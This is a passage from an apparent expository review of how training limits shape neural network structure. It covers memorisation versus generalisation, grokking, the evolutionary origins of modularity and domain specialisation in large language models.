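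Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on the linear regression task. By the end of training, networks given up to 128 tasks behaved roughly like the memorising predictor, and those given 362 or more behaved roughly like the generalising one. Transient generalisation was clear between 16 and 128 tasks. As the theory predicts, *λ* for the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for the general rule at about the point where transient generalisation began. Unexpectedly, *λ* stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which may mean that those networks had not fully memorised the tasks.

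The two formulas differ on how quickly the switching time grows with complexity. In the formula from singular learning theory, a loss difference of 0.01 and a difference in *λ* of 100 put the switch at about 117,000 examples. Doubling the difference in *λ* moves it to about 248,000, slightly more than twice as many. Doubling the complexity term in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula quadruples the time if *α* = 0.5, because they assume that networks use data less and less efficiently as training goes on. Carroll and colleagues use their formula only to predict the general pattern.

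Both formulas imply that a network will eventually memorise whenever memorising has the lower loss, yet Carroll and colleagues' networks with many tasks never stopped using the general rule. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was too little training, too little capacity or a flaw in the theory. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks that seemed settled on the general rule kept moving slowly toward memorising, relative to generalising. Some of their networks also stopped partway, which the formula does not predict.

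### When memorising comes first

Researchers had already found the opposite order in networks that learn arithmetic. These networks sometimes answer every training question correctly but fail on new ones until they have trained for much longer. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It proposed that such a network develops two *circuits*, or internal mechanisms, one that memorises the training answers and one that computes the remainder for any pair of numbers. Training usually includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, which favours the more *efficient* circuit, meaning the one that gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters. In *grokking*, the network memorises first, and training then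 gradually shifts strength to the general circuit. This happens if the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

A memorising circuit needs larger parameters as the dataset grows, but a general one does not, so there should be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already learned to add would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough subset of the data. It did, at nearly the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. They also found that near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks reached only partial accuracy on new questions, as if the two circuits were about equally efficient.

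The role of weight decay is less certain. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking can occur without it, and suggested that ordinary training has a similar effect. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking in networks without weight decay, even though the overall size of their parameters kept rising. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing weight decay after a network had learned the general rule lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. The network could therefore retain the rule without weight decay, but may still have needed it to find the rule. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a study by Manir and Rupa in which too little weight decay left networks memorising and too much kept them from learning the rule.

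Storage space does not determine which strategy comes first either. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on a similar division task. Small networks often had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers, yet learned the general rule without memorising first. They then measured how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers and to learn division. Both times fell as networks grew, but the memorising time fell faster, so above a certain size memorising was quicker.

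The network size at which the two times crossed predicted where grokking began. Across ten versions of the task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual sizes was 0.988, although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. Song and Ye also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently on large enough versions of the task. This was broadly correct, with five exceptions just beyond the predicted limit.

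The formula for in-context learning cannot explain why networks memorise first in these arithmetic tasks. Both strategies can answer the training questions perfectly, so Δ*L* is close to zero and the formula favours the simpler general rule from the start. Networks do end up with that rule, but they memorise first because the rule is slow to learn, even though it is simple to write down. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade-off does not cover grokking either, unless they include smaller terms that it normally leaves out. To predict a network's structure at a given point in training, we therefore need to know both how complex each solution is and how quickly training finds it.

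### From compressed code to a mechanism

To estimate *K*, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any data it needed, such as the table of urns, and compressed the result. This ignores that some operations may be easier than others for a transformer. In three of the classification conditions, the memorising and generalising programs were about equally long when there were few tasks, but the networks clearly memorised. To make the formula fit, the researchers multiplied the length of the generalising program by five.

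They also chose the two candidate strategies in advance, which is possible only because the tasks are simple enough for the best predictors to be known. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares two memorising and two generalising strategies on another prediction task. As the training data become more varied, one of the generalising strategies overtakes one of the memorising ones. A researcher with only one candidate of each kind could miss such a change or misjudge the level of variety at which it happens. Nobody has a complete list of candidates for a large language model.

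Even a perfect prediction of a network's outputs would not reveal its mechanism. A network whose predictions lie halfway between the two strategies may contain two circuits and average their answers, or it may have a single mechanism that gives intermediate answers. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that no competing circuits are needed. They studied kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of the input and cannot develop new circuits. On the linear regression task, it first predicted from the average of the training tasks, then came close to the general rule, and in theory would memorise the tasks if it had enough data. In their account, the general rule is roughly a simplified version of the memorising solution, and the learner reaches this version before it picks up the finer details of the training tasks.

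They tested this account on transformers, using 256 training tasks each time. They adjusted the tasks to vary how closely certain finer statistics matched those of a normal distribution. With the closest match, the network used the general rule throughout training, and with a partial match, it memorised later than usual. The closely and partially matched sets had the same number of tasks and the same kind of symmetry, so storing them should take about the same space. The size of the table alone therefore does not seem to explain when a network memorises.

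If Turnbull and Simon are right, a network that switches from generalising to memorising may be refining one mechanism rather than replacing it with another. Nanda and colleagues looked inside networks trained on addition with remainders and found that they compute the answer with trigonometric functions. Wurgaft and colleagues leave this kind of analysis of their own networks to future research.

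## When do limits on connections and neurons produce modules?

Limits on training and size help predict how much a network memorises, but not whether it does different jobs in different parts. Nayebi's informational modularity concerns only what a memory contains, so it doesn't settle this either. Researchers call separation in the wiring *structural modularity* and separation of jobs *functional modularity*, or specialisation. A network can be structurally modular without being functionally modular.

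### Two watchmakers

An early argument for expecting modules is that they reduce the time it takes to build a complex system. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he stops to answer the phone. Hora makes stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch. An interruption undoes only the unit he is working on.

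Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a piece. Hora finishes nine out of ten of the units he starts, while Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus needs 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact ratio is about 2,000, because Tempus adds an average of 2.3 million pieces per finished watch and Hora about 1,170. Simon concluded that the time evolution needs to produce a complex form depends critically on the number of stable intermediate forms.

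Simon called the resulting systems *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms. Temperatures even out quickly within each room and slowly between rooms, so over a short period we can study one room and ignore the rest. He also warned that if some complex systems lack this structure, we may largely fail to understand them.

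The watchmakers' argument depends on a limit on construction, since both kinds of watch work equally well once finished. It also assumes that unfinished assemblies fall apart when work is interrupted. Neural network training usually changes all the parameters a little at each step, so interrupting it loses almost no progress. We therefore need another reason to expect modules in such networks. Researchers have proposed two: structure in the environment, and the resources that connections inside the system use.

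### Goals that share subgoals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested the first explanation in 2005 by simulating the evolution of logic circuits. When the goal stayed the same, the evolved circuits worked but had no clear parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations, keeping its subgoals but changing how they were combined. For example, a circuit with four inputs might have to detect whether exactly one of the first two is on *and* exactly one of the last two is on. After the switch, the "and" becomes an "or".

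Both goals need the same two detectors. A circuit with a separate part for each detector can adapt by changing how it combines their outputs, while a circuit without separate parts may need changes throughout. Evolution under these changing goals produced modular circuits and reached a given level of performance faster than evolution under a fixed goal. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later used a model simple enough to solve mathematically to explain why modules appear so quickly.

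Wentworth concludes from this work that, in general, a system's modules evolve to match those of its environment. He expects the same of trained networks, and expects people who know the environment to be able to interpret the networks. If he is right, we could predict a system's modules by studying its tasks, without knowing much about its resource limits.

The effect is not dependable enough to support this conclusion. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that it appears only at certain rates of environmental change and not at all in some types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change by recombining the same subgoals.

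### A price on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested the second explanation with a goal that never changed. They evolved small networks to detect whether certain patterns were present in both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. In one condition, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced. In the other, shorter total wiring also helped, though the algorithm took wiring into account only 25% of the time. Each condition had 50 trials of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation.

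They measured structural modularity by *Q*, the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected from random wiring. They also switched networks that had reached perfect accuracy to a new task, in which a pattern on *either* side was enough, and made the reverse switch.

| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (*Q*) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
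| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to switch from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations needed to switch from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

To see why the penalty on connections mattered, Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of modularity and amount of wiring. They found perfectly accurate networks across the whole range, so accuracy alone did not determine their structure. But the perfect networks with the least wiring were highly modular. The penalty therefore narrowed the successful networks to a group with similar wiring, as the argument from limits to structure requires.

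When random mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. Modularity increased only when selection favoured networks with fewer or shorter connections. Penalising the number of connections worked as well as penalising their length.

But a network can have a higher *Q* without having divided up its task. Clune and colleagues also tested a task with no natural parts: reporting whether any four pixels were on. Penalizing connections raised modularity here too, though less than in the task with two sides. Some structural modularity can therefore come from limiting connections alone.

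The two explanations are compatible. Modularity was highest when Clune and colleagues combined changing goals with a penalty on connections. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar interaction in hierarchical tasks, whose subproblems contain smaller subproblems. The networks became both modular and hierarchical when connections were penalized, but did not become hierarchical without the penalty.

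Lower wiring cost does not always bring more modularity. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them at each time step, to predict a chaotic system. Selection rewarded only accurate prediction. Over the generations, wiring cost fell exponentially, but modularity settled in a narrow middle range. One possible reason is that evolution could adjust only five overall settings, such as network size and connections per neuron, and could not rearrange individual connections into clusters.

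### Modular wiring without specialised modules

Clune and colleagues let the wiring evolve and then checked whether it matched the task. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) instead built the modules in and tested whether they would specialise. Their network had two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside each module and a variable number between them. In the main experiment, each module received a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not.

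This task has an obvious division of labour. Each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, "odd" or "even". If *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist, the structural modularity of this network is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)),

which ranges from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for none. With a tenth of the connections, *Q* is 0.41, which researchers would normally consider very modular.

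Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- They trained a separate network to read each digit from the activity of one module.
- They trained a reader on both modules, silenced one of them, and measured how much worse the reader did on each digit.
- They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activity remained.

Each measure gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the first test reads a module's own digit correctly 91% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so they rescale the results so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. This gives 0.9 and 0.5, a difference of 0.4. If the other module also scores 0.4 higher on its own digit, the network's specialisation is 0.4.

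All three measures found only weak specialisation even when *Q* was above 0.4, but specialisation rose sharply as *Q* approached its maximum. A likely reason is that the task needs so little communication. Keeping a tenth of the connections between two modules of 25 neurons still leaves about 62 in each direction, which can easily carry more than one bit.

So structural modularity doesn't guarantee functional modularity. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* makes the same point about modular designs in general, and studies mathematically what simple linear modules need to specialise.

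Béna and Goodman then varied the number of neurons, the number of connections between modules and how often the two digits matched. Having few neurons or few connections led to specialisation, but which mattered more depended on the inputs. When each module received its own digit, the number of connections mattered most, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both digits.

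Specialisation also depended on the environment. The more often the digits matched, the less the modules specialised, since knowing one digit revealed a good deal about the other. Specialisation was stronger when Béna and Goodman replaced the digits with letters drawn from a different set for each module. Scarce resources were therefore not enough without a task made of parts worth separating.

Specialisation also changed while the network worked on a single pair of digits. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. It dropped no further if the pictures were static, but kept falling if fresh noise arrived at every step. A researcher could therefore classify the same network as specialised or unspecialised, depending on when they measured it.

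The measures can also miss a division of labour. When each module had its own output, one module often determined every decision while the other supplied information. The two modules clearly had different roles, but the specialisation score fell because the deciding module needed information about both digits. The networks were also small, and Béna and Goodman note that larger ones with harder tasks might specialise more readily.

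### Neurons with positions in space

In a brain, no engineer decides which neurons belong to which module, and long connections take up space and energy. Jascha Achterberg and colleagues imitated this in 2023 by giving each neuron in a recurrent network a position and making long connections expensive during training. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, extended the work to networks whose neurons fire in discrete spikes, as in the brain. Training minimises

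task error + *γ* Σ |*W*| × *D* × *C*,

where the sum covers all pairs of neurons. *W* is the strength of the connection between them, *D* is their distance and *C* measures how easily signals travel between them by all possible routes. The constant *γ* sets how much wiring matters compared with the task.

The networks had 100 neurons arranged in a box five neurons wide, five deep and four high. A connection between opposite corners is 6.4 times as long as one between neighbours, so distance alone makes the penalty on it 6.4 times as large. For comparison, Sheeran and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the total strength of the connections, regardless of their length. The spatial networks became more modular than these, both in a memory task and in recognising spoken digits.

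Sheeran and colleagues also measured *entropy*, which is high when a network spreads connection strength evenly and low when a few connections hold most of it. More modular spatial networks had lower entropy, whereas networks with the plain penalty could be modular and still have high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues infer that spatial networks have a much smaller range of modular structures. A smaller range makes structure easier to predict, but entropy measures only how strength is distributed, not what the modules compute. The spiking networks were also well short of perfect. Sheeran and colleagues included those with over 45% accuracy on the spoken digits, where guessing gives 5%.

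Achterberg and colleagues' networks had modular wiring, but many neurons responded to mixtures of variables. As in Béna and Goodman's experiment, separation in the wiring did not mean that each unit did only one job.

Training a network on many related tasks helps to separate the effect of wiring from that of the environment. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks with 400 neurons on 20 tasks from neuroscience that share subtasks. Earlier research had found that networks trained on such tasks form groups of neurons with similar functions even without a penalty on connection length, but these groups were scattered across the network. When Liu and colleagues added such a penalty and let neurons swap places if this shortened the wiring, the neurons in each group ended up close together, with no loss in performance. A penalty on connection strength alone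 did not bring them together.

In this case, the shared subtasks seem to explain why functional groups form, and the penalty on distance explains why each group occupies its own region. However, Béna and Goodman point out that both methods needed something besides a penalty on wiring. Achterberg and colleagues added the term for signal travel, and Liu and colleagues added the swaps. Most artificial networks also have no positions in space and no penalty on long connections, so this explanation applies to them less than to brains.

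### When energy separates variables

Limits on energy can also affect what individual neurons represent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that have to store several variables exactly while using as little energy as possible. In this paper, a representation is modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable, whether or not the wiring forms clusters.

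Suppose a network records two uncorrelated variables, temperature and wind speed, each rescaled to run from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. A neuron's firing rate cannot be negative, so each neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its rate at or above zero. In the simplest case, the comparison between neurons that each record one variable and neurons that mix both depends only on the squares of these baselines.

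Two separate neurons need a baseline of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If the coldest day can also be the calmest, a mixed neuron that adds the two variables needs a baseline of 2. Its penalty is 2² = 4, so separate neurons have the lower penalty. But if the coldest days are never calm and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1.2. Its penalty is then 1.2² = 1.44, so mixing has the lower penalty.

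Whether a representation is modular therefore depends on which combinations of extreme values occur. Earlier work had proved that an energy-efficient network separates variables that are statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the most energy-efficient representation is modular even if the variables are correlated, provided every combination of their extreme values occurs at least once.

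The full theorem for linear networks gives an exact test for modularity that works on any dataset. We plot each data point by its variables' values and draw the tightest outline without dents around all the points. We also draw an ellipse whose shape depends on each variable's lowest value and on the correlations between the variables. The most resource-efficient representation is modular if and only if the outline encloses the ellipse. In one example, removing a single data point changed the most efficient representation from modular to mixed.

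The theorem does not cover nonlinear networks, but experiments on them followed the same pattern. In one, a network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When all combinations were equally common, the network used separate neurons for the two answers. Removing the extreme combinations made neurons mix the answers much more than adding correlations that left those combinations in place, even when both changes made the answers equally dependent on each other. Without the limits on energy and negative activity, the network did not separate the answers at all.

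Dorrell and colleagues used the theory to explain a disagreement between two studies of grid cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced positions. The first study found that the cells kept encoding only position when the animal learned where rewards were, while the second found that they came to encode a mixture of position and reward. In the first study, periods with fixed rewards alternated with periods when rewards could be anywhere. In the second, the possible rewards stayed in fixed places all day, which meant that many combinations of position and reward never occurred.

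To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to track their own position and their distance and direction from a reward. They varied the share of rooms in which rewards appeared only in two fixed places. The networks kept the two kinds of information in separate neurons unless every room had fixed reward places, in which case neurons mixed the two.

The result assumes that the network must store everything perfectly, so one extremely rare event can determine the best structure. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the best representation ignored very rare combinations. To predict the structure of a real network, we therefore need some idea of which combinations are common enough to matter. The theorem also assumes more neurons than variables. With fewer neurons, a network may have to store features in overlapping form, as the Manhattan network stored its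 intersections.

A neuron that encodes only one variable can also appear to encode a mixture. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to keep track of three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would think the neurons for the third responded to a mixture of those two.

### Learning quickly or doing two things at once

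Separate parts can do different jobs at the same time, but each has to learn its job from its own experience. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, use this trade-off to explain why people cannot follow two conversations at once. They suggest that both conversations need the same representation of language. A brain with a separate language area for each ear could follow both, but it could not use what it learned from one ear to understand the other. A shortage of neurons is an unlikely explanation, because the brain has billions of them working in parallel.

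An example with invented numbers shows when sharing is worthwhile. Suppose a system can learn two related tasks in 1,000 hours with a shared part, or in 2,000 hours with separate parts. Each time both tasks come up together, the shared system has to do them in turn and loses a minute. It saved 60,000 minutes of learning, so it stays ahead until this has happened 60,000 times, which takes 164 years if the tasks coincide once a day but about six weeks if they coincide once a minute.

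Musslick and Masís think language is like the first case, because people need to learn it quickly and seldom need to decode two conversations at once. Vision is more like the second, because people constantly recognise faces, places and objects together, which may justify specialised representations. Practice can also change the balance. Some brain-imaging and modelling studies suggest that people get better at doing two tasks together by learning to represent them separately.

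The benefit of separation may be smaller for an AI system, because an operator can often run two copies of the same network when two tasks clash. This doubles the memory and computation but requires no further learning. It does not help when one copy has to do both tasks at once, for instance because each result depends on the other.

Limits on the finished system thus mostly favour separation, while limits on training data and time mostly favour sharing. In Simon's watchmaker example, however, a limit on construction favours separate units. The effect of each limit also depends on the task.

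| Scarce resource | What it tends to favour | When |
|---|---|---|
| Number or length of connections | Separate clusters in the wiring | Especially when the task has separate parts |
| Communication between existing modules | Separate jobs | When very few connections remain |
| Neurons in each module | Separate jobs | When one module is too small to do both |
| Energy for neural activity | Separate neurons for each variable | When the extreme values occur in all combinations; otherwise mixed neurons can be cheaper |
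| Training data or time | Shared parts | When the tasks have something in common |
| Time to complete several tasks | Separate parts | When the tasks often come up together |

A system under several of these limits can keep subtasks separate and still share neurons between tasks. In the 20 tasks that Liu and colleagues used, the best solution is to have separate groups of neurons for different subtasks and to use each group in every task that needs it. A researcher who looked for one module per task would therefore miss these groups.

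## Are large language models divided into modules?

Small networks can develop modules when researchers penalize connections or neural activity, but developers usually train large language models without such a penalty. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models still divide their work much as the human brain does. The brain has largely separate networks for language, for formal reasoning such as mathematics and code, for reasoning about physical objects, and for reasoning about other people's minds. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks to look for the same four domains in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

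### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in a detail that changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues recorded the activity of every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers on both versions. They then used a method called *attribution patching*, which gives each neuron the score

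(*a* − *a*′) × *g*,

where *a* is the neuron's activity on the original problem, *a*′ is its activity on the alternative, and *g* is how much the model's preference for the original answer rises with the neuron's activity. The score estimates the effect of replacing *a* with *a*′, which would otherwise take a separate run of the model for every neuron.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron with an activity of 10 in both cases scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it. The method therefore finds neurons whose activity differs between two problems and affects the answer, but misses neurons that both problems use equally.

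For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In a model with 2 million neurons to select from, each selection contains 2,000, so two tasks share about 460 if they are in the same domain and about 120 if they are not. Two random selections would share about 2. Tasks in different domains therefore share many more neurons than chance would produce, though even tasks in the same domain differ in over three-quarters of their selected neurons.

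A clustering program given only the overlaps largely recovered the four domains, with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But the domains' neurons lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, not in separate regions of the network. Only the language neurons are also common in early layers.

### Disabling the neurons

To check that the selected neurons matter, Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons selected for one task while the model worked on another. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains.

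| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. Nine of its tasks are arithmetic, and several of those are the same kind of sum written in digits or in words. Weighting each domain equally reduces the average loss within a domain from 25.9 points to about 19. For social reasoning, the losses inside and outside the domain do not differ by a statistically significant amount.

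"Disabling" is also a strong word for this intervention. Han and colleagues gave the neurons the values they would have had on the alternative version of the problem, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the score within formal reasoning by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to their average activity lowered it by only 8.0 points, and setting them to zero by 6.2. The losses were still larger within a domain than outside it, but the model kept most of its ability without these neurons, so other parts of the model must do much of the work or be able to take it over.

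### Wording and ability

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which could explain why they use the same neurons. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The best measure, a program that compares the meanings of sentences, matched the four domains with a score of only 0.39. After they controlled for this measure, tasks in the same domain still overlapped more, but the link was about a third as strong as when they controlled only for similarity in the models' own codes for individual words. Seven of the nine physical tasks also show the model two solved examples followed by a new case, and part of their overlap could come from using examples in this way.

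Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% to 9% in the other domains. Those low scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains, mostly because of the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6.

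They conclude that the division appears only in models that can solve the tasks. This rules out the possibility that the method finds four domains in any network. However, a model that gives the same answer to both versions may have no mechanism for telling them apart, in which case attribution patching would find little, however the model is organised. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of ability from that of size. Testing one large model at several points in its training would separate the two better.

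### Beyond the top 0.1%

The number of neurons selected makes a large difference. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds. The accuracy figures below are for Qwen2.5-32B only and weight each domain equally.

| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Accuracy lost within domains (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
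|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Larger selections overlap more by chance, but two random selections of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance explains little of the 10.2%. The neurons that matter most for a task are fairly specific to its domain, while many domains share a much larger group of less important neurons. A researcher would therefore see four modules in the top 0.1% of neurons, but a mostly shared network with some specialisation in the top 5%. Sharing may be more extensive than this, because the scores leave out anything that both versions of a problem use equally.

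Han and colleagues' evidence is for functional specialisation only, because none of these measurements shows whether the neurons in a domain interact more with one another than with the rest of the network, as the parts of a module do. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total that all later components receive, so the wiring does not separate the domains.

### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

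In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used a stricter test and found a weaker division. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten main tasks. Half tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half tested its use, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connections that keeps at least 85% of the model's performance when the researchers replace the signals on all other connections with misleading ones. A circuit must therefore be nearly enough to do the task on its own, whereas Han and colleagues' neurons only have to influence the answer.

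The circuits were small, averaging 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections, and overlapped little. The median overlap was 15% between two grammar tasks and 11% between two language-use tasks or one of each. If a single part of the network handled grammar, the overlap between grammar tasks should have been much higher. Every circuit also included all the model's feed-forward layers, which Hanna and colleagues describe as a shared backbone.

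The two types separated more clearly when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. They used a scale where 0 is the performance with misleading signals everywhere and 1 is that of the full model. The median score was 0.11 between grammar-type tasks, 0.14 between tasks of use, and 0.01 and 0.05 across types. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all the grammar-type tasks together, and the separation was sharper when the circuits were built from whole components or individual neurons. Overlap counts every connection equally, while this test gives more weight to the most important ones, so the difference between the two results fits Han and colleagues' finding that specialisation is greatest among the most important neurons. But 0.11 is still far below the score we would expect if one grammar module served every grammar task.

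In an earlier study, published in 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method from brain scanning to pick out the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of made-up words. Setting these neurons to zero harmed the models' language abilities. Hanna and colleagues object that the method is likely to select neurons that are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and that removing such neurons damages a model in general. Han and colleagues partly answer this objection for their own method, because disrupting the language neurons they found barely affected other domains. They also report that AlKhamissi and colleagues got mixed results when using the brain-scanning method to look for reasoning neurons.

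### Does specialisation need an energy budget?

The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and activating only a few neurons for each task saves some of it. This is one proposed reason for the brain's specialised networks. Language models are not under this pressure, because their training objective does not penalise active neurons. Han and colleagues find that the models specialise anyway, and infer that specialisation does not require a limit on energy use. The inference holds for whatever degree of specialisation their results show, although saving energy may still have shaped the brain.

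Scarcity in general may still matter, because the models' parameters, data and training steps were limited. Han and colleagues' explanation is that separate neurons prevent interference. If the same neurons carry two kinds of information, a change that improves the model's arithmetic can disturb its grammar. But this interference is a problem mainly because neurons are limited, and repairing a disturbed skill takes more data and training steps. Scarcity may therefore lead to specialisation through interference.

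Comparing the six models can't show whether limited resources cause specialisation, because nobody varied their resources one at a time. If a shortage of neurons drove specialisation, we might expect smaller models to separate the domains more. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was higher in the smaller of the two Qwen models (4.8 against 4.1) but lower in the smaller of the two Mistral models (3.5 against 4.3). Training networks of several widths on the same data would be a better test.

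*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) describes a training method based on interference between domains. If examples from different domains would change a group of parameters in similar ways, the method tends to assign the group to a shared module. If one domain has most of the influence and the others would change the parameters in different directions, it favours a specialised module for that domain. On six artificial tasks, this method produced more exactly correct answers than ordinary training, which suggests that ordinary training leaves some harmful interference in place. However, the method requires each example to be labelled by domain, so people decide in advance what the modules will be.

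### The same image from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) expect ordinary training to produce a much less orderly structure than modules. Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that training toward a fixed objective tends to split a single concept among several disconnected mechanisms and to mix together things that should be independent. They compare the result to a program full of copied and pasted code.

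Kumar and colleagues take their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each image is the complete output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One line of images led to a skull. The researchers rearranged the skull's network into layers, then took a second network with the same layout and random starting values and trained it to draw the same skull. The two images are effectively identical.

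The bred network represents the skull's symmetry in its early layers and uses the same components for both halves. Changing one connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network shows no symmetry until its final layer, and changing its connections distorts the picture. Both networks fit within the same limits and perform equally well, so neither size nor performance determined their structure. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of learning, because the bred images became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull.

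*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that few solutions to a given problem are orderly. Limiting description length would not necessarily select the orderly ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of a skull may have no separate control for the jaw, since a single still picture doesn't need one.

The researchers also considered whether the trained network only looked disorganised because they had examined individual neurons instead of combinations of them. The disorder remained when they tried other combinations and when they changed many connections at once in random directions. They accept that more data might lead a network to unify its mechanisms, and suggest testing this with many pictures of skulls, but they expect fracture to persist wherever data are scarce. The breeding algorithm does not seem to explain the difference,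 because earlier researchers who used it to evolve networks toward fixed target images got larger networks than Picbreeder's users had. But people like symmetry, and Picbreeder's users could select for it in every generation, while gradient training on one picture had no such guidance.

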